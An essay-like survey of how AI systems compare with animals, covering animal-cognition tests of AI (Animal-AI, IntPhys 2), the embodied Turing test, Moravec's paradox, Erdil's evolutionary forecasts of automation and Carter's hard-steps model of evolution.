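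### Tasks on which animals beat people

Humans, supposedly the higher species, do not always outperform other animals. A bloodhound follows scents that no person can detect. Animals have also beaten people at tasks that look more intellectual. In 2010 Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder gave pigeons a version of the Monty Hall problem, in which a player picks one of three options, the experimenter eliminates a losing one, and the player may stay or switch. Switching wins two times out of three. After a month of practice the pigeons switched almost every time, while students given 200 trials were still switching only about two-thirds of the time.

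A more famous example is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Chimpanzees learned to touch, in order, the positions of numerals that had flashed briefly on a screen, and some reports said they outperformed students. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that the chimpanzees had practised for a year. With five numerals, the chimpanzees performed within the human range, and with six they scored 65%, compared with 80% for people.

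Someone committed to a single scale can reasonably call the pigeons' victory a curiosity, since people beat pigeons at so many other tasks. But this requires adding up wins and losses, and the total depends on which tasks are counted.

### Why abilities need not form a line

Suppose we score every system on *n* abilities and rank system *x* above system *y* if *x* scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. If *x* is better at one ability and *y* at another, neither ranks above the other. Mathematicians call this a partial order because it ranks only some pairs.

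The share of pairs we can't rank grows quickly as we add abilities. If the abilities are unrelated, and each is equally likely to favour either system, the chance that one system wins on all *n* is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. With four abilities that is one in eight, and with ten it is one in 512. The chance is higher if abilities tend to rise and fall together, and if they always did, every system would lie on a single scale. Correlations like Deaner's, between the scores of different kinds of animal, are therefore relevant to whether such a scale exists.

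Here is an example with invented scores from 0 to 10. The child is about four years old, and the language model is text-only and has no body.

| Ability | Cat | Child | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing around a strange room | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Finding a hidden toy | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Conversation | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Algebra | 0 | 1 | 9 |

A cat climbs better than a child, a child finds toys better than a language model, and a language model does algebra better than either. None of the three is better than another at everything, so to rank them we have to decide how much each ability counts and take a weighted average.

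| Weights for climbing, toy, conversation and algebra | Cat | Child | Language model | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 3.5 | 5.25 | 4.5 | Child |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 6.8 | 5.7 | 1.8 | Cat |
| 10%, 10%, 40%, 40% | 1.4 | 4.2 | 7.2 | Language model |

Shifting weight from climbing to conversation and algebra reverses the order. Other weights can produce any of the six possible orders from the same scores. Equal weights are no more neutral than any others, because they depend on how finely we divide the list. Splitting "algebra" into algebra, geometry and calculus would raise mathematics from a quarter of the total to half.

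LeCun might object that there are objective grounds for choosing the weights. Perhaps finding the toy draws on an ability to predict the physical world that all real intelligence needs, while a language model's conversation draws mostly on stored text. He may be right, but this is a theory of how minds work and needs its own evidence. If climbing were left out as mere athletics, the child would rank above the cat on every remaining task, but the cat and the language model would still be unranked, because the cat is better at finding the toy and the model is better at conversation.

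Some researchers no longer try to place humans and animals on a single scale. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, citing Laland and Seed's *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (2021), suggests that each human mental trait might exist elsewhere in nature and that only the combination is unique. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) proposes maps with several dimensions on which to place cells, animals, robots and AI systems. Large regions of these maps are empty, which Solé and colleagues attribute to the accidents of evolution, physical limits and what engineers have so far been able to build. On such a map, a machine that is good at mathematics but can't do kitchen tasks is less puzzling, because it occupies a region that no animal happened to reach.

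### Ladder charts in AI forecasting

AI forecasters have often drawn charts that place animals and humans on a single scale. Hans Moravec plotted the speed of computers against his estimates of the processing power of animal brains. In *Robot* (1999), he expected machines with the power of a lizard's brain around 2010, a mouse's around 2020, a monkey's around 2030 and a human's around 2040. A similar chart in Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) showed how much computation $1,000 would buy each year, with marks for an insect brain, a mouse brain, a human brain and all human brains combined.

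Charts that measure only processing power necessarily place brains on a single scale, but abilities may not arrive in the order that scale suggests. Language models were solving difficult mathematical problems before any robot could move through the world as well as a mouse. Moravec had expected robots to learn from experience at mouse level, model the world at monkey level, and reason abstractly only at human level.

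Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, wrote in 2008 that a village idiot and Einstein would be at almost the same point on a scale of intelligence that included mice and chimpanzees, although people imagine the two men at opposite ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014) to argue that AI might seem stupid for a long time and then pass through the whole human range very quickly. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* extends the scale from zero to the limit set by physics, which leaves plenty of room above humans.

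LeCun finds the same scale reassuring because he reasons that machines that have not reached a cat's intelligence must be far from the top. Yudkowsky and Bostrom take little comfort in a low position, since the distance from there to Einstein and beyond may be short. Neither side can infer the speed of progress from the scale alone. It is also unclear where today's systems belong on it, because a system that passes the bar exam but cannot load a dishwasher would need at least two positions.

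## How AI systems do on tests designed for animals

Researchers can compare machines with animals more directly by giving machines tests that psychologists designed for animals. These tests cannot depend on language, because researchers can't explain a task to a pigeon or ask it what it was thinking. That makes them useful for testing AI, since a language model may have read the right answer without being able to act on it.

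The tests also include controls against shortcuts. A rat that finds food in a maze may have worked out where the food must be, or it may have learned to turn towards a dark patch on the wall. Comparative psychologists, who study how different species think and learn, test these explanations by changing details that should not matter, such as the patch. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, argue that AI needs the same controls, since neural networks often do well on problems like those in their training and then fail when an irrelevant detail changes.

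### Looking for a hidden reward

The Animal-AI environment is a video game that simulates an animal laboratory. A person or a program steers a small round body through a fenced square arena, 40 body-widths across, which can contain walls, ramps, tunnels and blocks to push. Green balls take the place of food, and touching a red patch of floor ends the game in failure.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of object permanence in which the program's body is frozen in place while a green ball drops out of sight behind a wall. The program then takes control. At each step it receives an image of what is in front of the body and chooses one of nine actions, such as moving forwards or turning six degrees to the right. The score starts at zero and falls steadily, at a rate of one point over the full time limit, until the program touches the ball, which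 adds the ball's value to the score. A program that takes half the allotted time to reach a ball worth one point therefore scores 0.5. The researchers set a pass mark in advance.

A program that had only learned to steer towards anything green would fail once the green ball disappeared. A program that always looked behind the nearest wall would pass without remembering anything, so other versions of the test have several hiding places. In another version, the lights go out while the ball rolls behind a wall.

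### The 2019 competition

In 2019 Matthew Crosby and colleagues used the environment to run a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. Entrants knew which objects the tests would contain but not what the tests were. The 300 tests, each in three versions, ranged from collecting food in plain view to using blocks as tools. Most of the more than 60 entrants used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards.

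*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), an earlier paper on the platform, reports that the leading programs scored around 40% while the competition was still running, and puts human performance close to 100%. The programs did fairly well at finding their way around and choosing between rewards, but much worse at planning and object permanence.

That figure for people was too high, at least for children. Voudouris and colleagues gave 40 of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten, who played online from home. They compared the children with 30 competition programs that could at least reach visible food. The children earned 61% of the available points on average, and the programs earned 34%. The two best programs, Trrrrr and ironbar, each earned about 49%, more than roughly a fifth of the children did.

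The programs matched the children at collecting food and choosing between visible rewards, but did worse on all the other tasks. When food lay behind a transparent barrier, both top programs drove into the barrier and kept pushing. Cats tested by Forman and colleagues also walked straight up to a transparent barrier and then sat down, so this failure does not put the programs below cats.

Other failures look more like the result of shortcuts. On a simple food-finding task, the programs' scores changed sharply when the walls, floor and ceiling had odd colours. Trrrrr could get round a Y-shaped fence to food on the inside, but failed when it started inside the fence and the food was outside. Of two tests of waiting for a better reward, Ironbar did well on one and Trrrrr on the other, so it is doubtful that either had a general ability to wait.

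Voudouris and colleagues later tested a newer learning program, Dreamer-v3, which builds a world model and uses it to simulate extra practice. After training on one version of every test, it would have finished 25th out of 64, two places above a program that followed simple hand-written rules. PPO, a standard learning method, would have come 61st, one place below a program that moved at random. Trrrrr and ironbar both used customised versions of PPO, so these rankings probably depend as much on how the developers trained each program as on the method they chose.

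### Language models in the arena

*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models that accept images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, by having them control the simulated body. None had special training for the arena. The model received a picture and replied with a short script built from three types of command. "Go" moved the body a given distance, "Turn" rotated it by a given angle, and "Think" let the model write down its reasoning. The environment ran the whole script before sending the next picture, and a model could write at most 30 scripts per task.

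On the same 40 tests the children had taken, the models passed some of the easiest tasks and succeeded only occasionally on the rest. The children did better at every level of difficulty, and the models never beat the average of the ten best competition programs. Mecattaf and colleagues then added a worked example of a solved task to the prompt, in place of the tutorial video the children had watched. GPT-4o improved on two of the three easiest groups of tasks, Gemini got worse on two, and Claude improved on one and got worse on another.

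Steering may have caused much of the trouble. A model that turned 180 degrees in one command never saw a ball that lay 90 degrees to its right. The models also often aimed almost correctly, narrowly missed the ball and ended up beyond it. The children and the competition programs could adjust at every step. A model that can't reliably hit a ball in plain view will also fail to reach a hidden one, whether or not it remembers where the ball went, so the low scores on harder tasks are difficult to interpret. The scores are also for models from 2024.

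*Of Mice and Machines* (2025) reports an experiment without this handicap, since the language model chose an action at every step. The model had to cross an arena to a goal while avoiding a predator that was sometimes out of view, and the researchers compared its behaviour with that of mice. The model entered without any apparent strategy, even while writing that it was "Moving cautiously towards the goal". It reacted to the predator once it came into view, but lacked the mice's more subtle and adaptable tactics. Programs trained by reinforcement learning were often reckless too. Some of the gap between the model and the mice may reflect differences in motivation, since mice have good reason to fear predators and the model had only a description of the task.

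### Impossible events in videos

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems by having them judge videos, which requires no steering. It adapts the surprise experiments that psychologists use with infants, similar to the ones with cats and rattling boxes. Its 1,416 computer-generated videos test whether a viewer expects hidden objects to continue existing, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another.

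Each scene comes in four versions. In one example, a ball rolls towards a brick and either bounces off, which is possible, or passes through it, which is impossible. In the other two versions there is no brick, so rolling straight on is possible and bouncing is impossible. The brick appears in one possible and one impossible video, and so does each path the ball takes. This means a model can't succeed by noticing only the brick or only the path.

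Bordes and colleagues asked people and language models whether the videos were plausible. For models that predict video, they used prediction error as a measure of surprise and checked whether it was larger for impossible events. The table shows how some of them did on the hardest videos, whose answers Meta keeps private, and on the original IntPhys test, which used much simpler scenes. Guessing would score 50%.

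| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, private videos |
|---|---|---|
| People | Not given | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o | Not given | 53.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 56.1% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 56.4% |

V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 are video-trained world models of the kind LeCun favours. V-JEPA scored almost perfectly on the original test but did little better than chance when the scenes looked realistic, the camera moved and objects stayed hidden for longer, so its ability was narrower than the first score suggested. Bordes and colleagues suspect that the heavier demands on short-term memory are partly responsible for the drop. The models were compared with people, so the results do not show whether they are better or worse than a cat.

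The results from 2026 are not much better. Two groups used probes, which are simple functions fitted to a network's internal activity to test whether it contains some piece of information. A probe can find information that a model has but doesn't use in its answers. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes sorted possible from impossible IntPhys 2 videos with between 55% and 68% accuracy, both for models that generate video and for models that only analyse it. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), from November, reports about 58% for a large version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the same model identified which of four visual styles a video had about 98% of the time, though the two tasks are too different to compare directly. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, where developers can submit results on the private videos, lists a human score of 92.4%.

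Language models have continued to struggle with related tests. *PhysMind* (2026) includes results for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, on pairs of videos. In each pair, objects start in the same places but differ in a hidden property, such as friction, that changes what they hit. GPT-5.5 predicted both outcomes correctly for 22.4% of pairs, compared with 22.9% for random guessing.

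Models may fail on matched pairs because they rely more on knowledge memorised during training than on the video they are shown. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when it asked models for numerical answers about more than 3,300 combinations of video and text. A model that relies on memorised knowledge in this way will tend to give the same answer to both halves of a pair, and so get one wrong.

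### The embodied Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether a person exchanging written messages with it could tell it from a human. Zador and colleagues adapted this idea into an "embodied Turing test" for the artificial animals they want researchers to build. Each species would have its own version, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Zador and colleagues expect that a system that passed for one species would be fairly easy to adapt to others, perhaps even to humans, because animals share so many basic skills.

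LeCun's co-authors on the proposal include Yoshua Bengio, with whom he shared the 2018 Turing Award, and several researchers at Google DeepMind. The group asks governments to help fund a shared computing platform, which they compare to a particle accelerator. In 2023 the group wrote that no AI system was close to passing the proposed test. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Anthony Zador still held that animals from ants to octopuses move and handle objects far better than robots.

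*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) proposes a smaller version that researchers could run now. They would raise newborn chicks in tightly controlled surroundings, give a simulated chick the same visual experience, and compare how well each recognises objects from new angles. If the simulated chick did worse, a difference in visual experience could not explain it.

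The full test seems a flawed milestone toward general intelligence, too demanding in some respects and too lenient in others. An artificial cat would have to be as uninterested in psychologists' toys as a real cat, which has little to do with intelligence. Yet a controller trained on recordings of cats might behave convincingly in a familiar room but fail in a new one. Zador and colleagues include generalisation among the things to measure, so they could meet the second objection by testing in unfamiliar places.

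Researchers also disagree about a more basic question, whether engineers need to match animals at all. Critics of brain-inspired AI often say that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. Zador and colleagues reply that planes don't have to fly like birds, whereas a major goal of AI is to reach human level. They say engineers who wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch should study birds closely. This is a good argument for anyone who wants a machine with an animal's skills, but a weaker one for anyone who mainly wants useful work from AI, since planes are faster than birds and carry more even though they can't land on a branch.

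### Missing abilities and unsuitable interfaces

Failure on any of these tests may mean that a system lacks an ability, or that the test makes the ability hard to show. The Animal-AI study illustrates the second possibility. Infants can pull a string to bring an object closer at around 42 weeks, but children aged six to ten did badly on the game's version, in which they had to use a large hook to drag food out of a danger zone. The game had no "pull" action, and the hook was so big that the children could not see the whole scene at once. The children's overall performance was also linked to their experience with video games and not to their age.

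An interface can also favour the machine. The AI agents Trrrrr and ironbar beat the average child at navigating when the lights went out, but they received their own speed as numbers, while the children had to read it off the screen.

One way to separate the two explanations is to test people through the machine's interface. For the language models, this would mean giving children one picture at a time and making them write scripts. Google DeepMind's proposal *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. It also recommends testing each ability in several formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores.

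Researchers can also keep the movements the same and change only what the system has to understand. If a program reaches a ball when the wall in front of it is low enough to see over, but not when a taller wall in the same place hides the ball, steering can't be the problem, because the route is identical. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) applies similar reasoning statistically, using the pattern of results across 69 of the competition's tasks to estimate the separate abilities of 68 programs. The competition programs' trouble with barriers and hidden objects probably did reflect missing abilities, since their developers had trained them to use the arena's controls and the programs could reach visible food about as well as children.

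The reverse approach is to keep the task and improve the interface. Mecattaf and colleagues suggest letting language models act at every step, or training them on simple steering first. If their scores on tests with hidden objects then rose sharply, the earlier failures would be weak evidence that they lack object permanence. *PhysMind* reports a control of this kind for video. The original clips marked the important objects only briefly, so the researchers coloured them throughout. Gemini 3 Flash improved modestly overall, and by 28 percentage points on matched pairs in one scenario involving friction, which suggests it had sometimes been losing track of the objects. Three other models improved little or not at all, so their errors had another cause.

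Successes need checking too, since a video model's prediction error, or "surprise", may be higher for an impossible event because of something irrelevant in the background. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) therefore proposes measuring whether this error rises at the place and moment where the object does something impossible.

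## The argument from the time evolution spent on each ability

Programs that can write an essay often lose track of a ball that rolls behind a wall. The best-known explanation for this imbalance is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and people have been reasoning for a tiny fraction of that time, so perhaps seeing and moving are the hard part of intelligence. Zador and colleagues argue from this history that engineers should build an animal's abilities first. Others use it to predict that machines will do science long before they can do plumbing.

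### Brooks's timeline

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology known for insect-like walking robots, made this argument in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He began with a timeline of life on Earth. The dates below are his, and biologists would now revise some of them.

| Stage | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion |
| Photosynthesis | 2.5 billion |
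| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million |
| Mammals | 250 million |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million |
| Writing | Under 5,000 |

If the 3.5 billion years were a single day, humans would arrive in the last 62 seconds and writing in the last eighth of a second. Brooks concluded that language, problem solving, expert knowledge and reason are "pretty simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He defined this essence as the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. Evolution had spent most of its time on this ability, so he thought it was much harder than the others.

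Brooks used "once" to say that reasoning is simple for a creature that can already sense and move. His timeline can't show how hard it would be to build something that reasons without sensing or moving, because it includes no such creature.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec had noticed a similar pattern in computers. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers and intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

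Moravec argued that the sensory and motor parts of the brain are the product of a billion years of evolution, and that we are so good at seeing and walking that they feel easy. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". On this view, long division feels hard because our brains are bad at it, not because it takes much computation.

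Moravec made two claims in the same passage that support opposite forecasts. He said that reasoning works only because older sensorimotor knowledge supports it, which implies that engineers must give a machine that knowledge before it can reason well. His other claim, that abstract thought is "not all that intrinsically difficult", implies that machines should master reasoning first and learn to see and move well much later.

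The evolutionary dates fit both forecasts, since they only show the order in which abilities appeared in one line of animals. To choose between the forecasts, we need other evidence, such as a machine that reasons well but moves badly. Language models seem to be such machines, but they learned from text written by people who had the older abilities, so they may have acquired some of them indirectly.

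Moravec himself expected machines to develop in the same order as animals. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) suggested a "loose parallel" with animal evolution as one possible course for machines, and compared the best robots of the day with the simpler invertebrates. He forecast mouse-level, monkey-level and then human-level robots, with abstract reasoning coming last. Since he also thought reasoning was easy for computers, he may have had two kinds of reasoning in mind. The 1970s programs he admired worked out how to stack blocks according to fixed rules, while his human-level robots would reason about a physical world they had learned to model.

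### Erdil's refinement

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Ege Erdil (2024), a former researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, tries to work out which abilities evolution should have made hard to copy. Erdil starts with how much information evolution could have stored in the brain. A human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, so a list of their strengths at one byte each would fill 100 terabytes. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, though at two bits per pair it would be nearer 750. By either figure, the list would be over 100,000 times larger than the genome, so a child can't inherit most of it. The genome can specify the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest.

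Moravec wrote of a billion years of experience encoded in the brain, but the genome has little room for experience. On Erdil's account, evolution has mainly refined how the brain learns, along with the eyes, ears and other equipment it learns through. In a 2019 paper, Anthony Zador used the genome's limited capacity to reach a different conclusion, that the genome holds compressed rules for wiring the brain and that much of an animal's competence is innate. A short rule can produce a great deal of useful wiring, so we can't tell from the genome's size how much of a cat's skill is learned.

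Erdil next estimates how much computation a person's learning takes. He assumes that each synapse does the equivalent of about one arithmetic operation whenever it fires, and that it fires between 1 and 100 times a second. This implies that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, similar to one H100, a chip widely used for AI. A person lives for roughly a billion seconds before turning 30, so their brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations in that time. In 2024, the largest AI systems used at least this much computation, and far more data than a person sees. They still did worse than people at many tasks, so Erdil infers that the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks.

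He expects the brain's algorithms to be best for abilities that are old and in which improvement has long helped animals survive and reproduce. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old too, but being good at it helps an animal little if the rest of its species is bad at it. The kind of reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees would be useful, but is too recent for evolution to have refined it much.

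Erdil also explains that we misjudge which tasks are hard because we tend to call a task easy if nearly everyone does it about equally well. But strong selection for an ability over a long time also brings everyone close to the best available design. One mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as their neighbour's. As a rough test, he therefore suggests that the wider the gap between typical and top performers with equal training, the sooner we should expect AI to take over the task.

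From all this he predicted in December 2024 that AI would partly or fully automate the following work relatively early:

- the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images, where people don't mind that the artist is a machine
- much of the remote work of senior managers, although he expected shortages of data and social and legal obstacles to keep people in the jobs themselves

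He expected machines to take longer to replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He did not expect this for all in-person jobs, since teachers and pharmacists need little dexterity.

### The predictions two years later

The first two predictions have held up well. By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades and were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. The prediction about physical work has also held up so far, since LeCun could still say in July that no robot was nearly as smart as a house cat.

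It is less clear how much credit the evolutionary theory deserves. When Erdil wrote, software was already among the things language models did best. Computers can also check answers automatically in mathematics and programming, so developers can train a model on millions of its own attempts. Someone who knew these facts and nothing about evolution could have made the same two predictions. Novel writing and management would distinguish the explanations better, because they are recent skills with large differences in talent, but their results can't be checked automatically.

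Driving seems to count against Erdil's argument. It depends heavily on perception and on avoiding moving obstacles, which animals have done for hundreds of millions of years. Yet driverless cars already carry passengers on public roads, while people still do many desk jobs. However, Waymo, which runs many of these cars, started testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, so driving did prove difficult to automate.

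### Why a long wait need not mean a hard problem

Brooks measures how long evolution took to reach an ability, while Erdil measures how long evolution has been improving it since. The two can differ, because an ability might take a billion years to appear and then change very little.

An obvious problem with Brooks's measure is that there were no vertebrates in the first five-sixths of his timeline, and no animals at all for most of that period. Life spent much of this time developing the chemistry of cells. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that engineers can skip this work because computers run on electricity. Starting the timeline at the first vertebrates would not change the proportions much, though, because humans would still appear in the last half of one percent.

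A more serious problem is that a lack of oxygen may have delayed evolution. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that Earth was unfit for complex life for most of its history. The air held only traces of oxygen for up to the first 52% of that history and did not settle near today's level until about 400 million years ago. People need at least 53% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88%. Large, active animals with big brains might have evolved much sooner if there had been enough oxygen.

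Occupied niches can have a similar effect, because a lineage that has an ability and fills the available space may stop others from developing it. Extinction can also erase earlier instances of an ability. Plants and algae, for example, got their photosynthetic machinery when an ancestor absorbed a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. They then found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same with another bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had died out long ago, we would probably never have known that it had happened a second time.

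Recent abilities can also have been harder to evolve than their timing suggests. Brooks was impressed by how quickly humans followed apes, but if the conditions for human-level intelligence were in place long before apes, evolution went all that time without producing it. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) sees no fundamental reason why a species capable of technology could not have arisen at any point in the last 500 million years. Counted from the start of that period, reasoning took about as long to arrive as anything else on the second half of Brooks's timeline.

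### The hard-steps model

Watson and Mills et al. both respond to an argument the physicist Brandon Carter made in 1983. Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years, and thought this a strange coincidence, since biology and the physics of stars are largely unrelated. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to be on a younger planet. If it usually takes vastly longer than a star lasts, almost no planets produce it, but the few that do tend to produce it fairly late.

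Carter proposed that our ancestors had passed through a small number of "hard" steps. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, defines these as steps that were against the odds in the time available. Suppose there are *n* of them. They must happen in order, and each has a small, constant chance of happening in any year once the previous one is complete. The chance of completing them all within a time *t* then rises roughly as *t*ⁿ. If we look only at planets that complete every step within a habitable period *T*, the average time of step number *m* is

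*mT* / (*n* + 1).

The formula does not depend on how hard each step is. On the successful planets, the hard steps are evenly spaced on average, even if one is a thousand times less likely than another.

Shulman and Bostrom explain this by quoting an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone who tries this fails, and we hear only about the successes. In one successful run, the times in order were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easiest locks stand out, but the times don't distinguish the one-hour lock from the 100-hour lock. A lock that takes a million years on average would have a similar time, because anyone who opened it within the hour must have been extremely lucky.

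Brooks's timeline resembles a record of one successful run of evolution. If two of its stages were hard in Carter's sense, we can infer almost nothing about which was harder from the time that passed before each.

We can, however, estimate the number of hard steps from the timeline. Watson takes the habitable period to be about 5.7 billion years, which means humans appeared 80% of the way through. Setting *n* / (*n* + 1) equal to 0.8 gives four steps. He then allows for delays after some steps, such as the hundreds of millions of years between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the build-up of oxygen in the air. With 1.5 billion years of delay in total, the best fit falls to two or three steps, one of which is the emergence of humans. His candidates for the others are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells.

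Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that slow changes to the planet set the pace of evolution. They don't claim to have refuted Carter's model, and Watson accepts that their alternative is defensible. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson's response to an early version of their argument, allows for both hard steps and delays, with fewer hard steps if delays used up some of the time. If astronomers eventually find that oxygen produced by living things is common on other planets, photosynthesis was probably not a hard step.

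The disagreement matters more for whether we are alone in the galaxy than for Brooks's argument. If there were hard steps, the gaps between them don't show how difficult each one was. If there were none, the gaps mostly reflect conditions on the planet. Carter's model gives Brooks some support on recent history. Two hard steps would be very unlikely to fall within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there was at most one. But one would be enough to make human reasoning very hard to reach, and all eight lists of hard steps that Mills and colleagues compiled include the origin of humans.

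### What observers can learn from their own history

Carter's reasoning depends on an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain histories produce observers. Even if human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who asks how often it evolves will live on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom use this to criticise optimists such as Moravec, who had argued that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should soon manage it too.

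Philosophers disagree about how far the effect reaches. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. They all come from planets where intelligence evolved, so our existence is no evidence that it evolved easily. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour theories on which more observers exist. This multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to overwhelm almost any fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will find this an objectionable way to settle a question about biology.

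Without the self-indication assumption, we have to look for abilities that evolved outside our own ancestry, where the selection effect is weaker. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved good memories and the ability to use tools, and crows and elephants did so separately. Getting from a primitive nervous system to a clever animal therefore can't be extraordinarily difficult, unless that ancestor had some rare feature that made it possible.

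This evidence points in nearly the opposite direction from Brooks's conclusion. Evolution has produced clever animals several times, but human-level reasoning only once that we know of. That one case may have required enormous luck, which we could not see because of the selection effect. Or human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to reach from a crow's or an ape's, and the first species to reach it prevents the others from following. Our species did take over the niche for tool-users and outlast every other human species.

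### Time spent improving an ability

None of this weakens Erdil's argument much, because it requires only that selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, however long they took to appear. He acknowledges that the argument is weaker if evolution reached a nearly perfect design for the eye or the leg early on, since the remaining time would then have added little. He thinks AI's poor performance on some tasks suggests that there was plenty to improve, but he doesn't consider this decisive.

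Some of those millions of years of improvement may also have gone into meeting limits that an engineer with a data centre can ignore. A cat's brain, for example, has to fit in its skull, grow from a single cell and run on the energy in a few mice.

Estimating the computation needed to repeat evolution gives some idea of how poor a guide evolutionary time is to how hard an ability is to build. Shulman and Bostrom imagine simulating every neuron of every animal over a billion years. To finish within a year, a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the fastest machine in 2012 performed 10¹⁶. But most of those neurons belonged to insects, and much of the selection was for traits such as parasite resistance, so an engineer would leave out nearly all of the simulation. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude,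 and that nobody knows which.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, tries to turn this uncertainty into a forecast. He takes 10⁴⁵ operations as a physical limit on the search evolution could have done. He assumes that matching the brain's algorithms could take anywhere from the computation AI developers have already used up to that limit, with each tenfold increase equally likely to be enough. He expects the total they have used to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 or more remaining tenfold increases. This gives about a 20% chance of matching the brain's algorithms by then, which he halves in case the model is wrong. He then says the true figure should be well above 10%, since developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computation. Few people would put much confidence in these numbers, but they do show that evolution having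 taken a billion years does little to rule out success by 2030.

### Whether there is a paradox to explain

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, doubts that the pattern exists. He asks readers to imagine a chart of all possible tasks, with difficulty for people on one axis and difficulty for AI on the other. Researchers talk about two of its four quadrants: tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, such as playing soccer, because they make good challenges, and tasks that are hard for people but easy for AI, such as searching the web, because they make good products.

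The other two quadrants are full of uninteresting tasks. People and computers can both play noughts and crosses or judge how bright a picture is. Neither can reliably pick hit songs, predict stock prices or read certain ancient scripts. If researchers ignore these tasks, the remaining ones will make it look as if what is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa, even if there is no such relationship across all tasks.

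This is a good reply to the popular slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. But Moravec's original observation only compared reasoning with perception and movement, and Erdil's theory predicts a task's difficulty from its evolutionary history. Erdil's theory still needs to be tested on tasks chosen in advance, as Narayanan asks, and nobody has done that.

An informal comparison of when abilities evolved and when computers acquired them gives mixed results. Vision is far older than language, yet computers made their great advance in recognising objects around 2012, several years before they could hold a fluent conversation. Narayanan adds that the main ideas behind this advance existed before Moravec published his book, and that researchers lacked only the right chips. He warns that robotics could improve just as suddenly. However, recognising objects is only part of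 seeing, and models that do it well still fail to detect when a ball passes through a brick.

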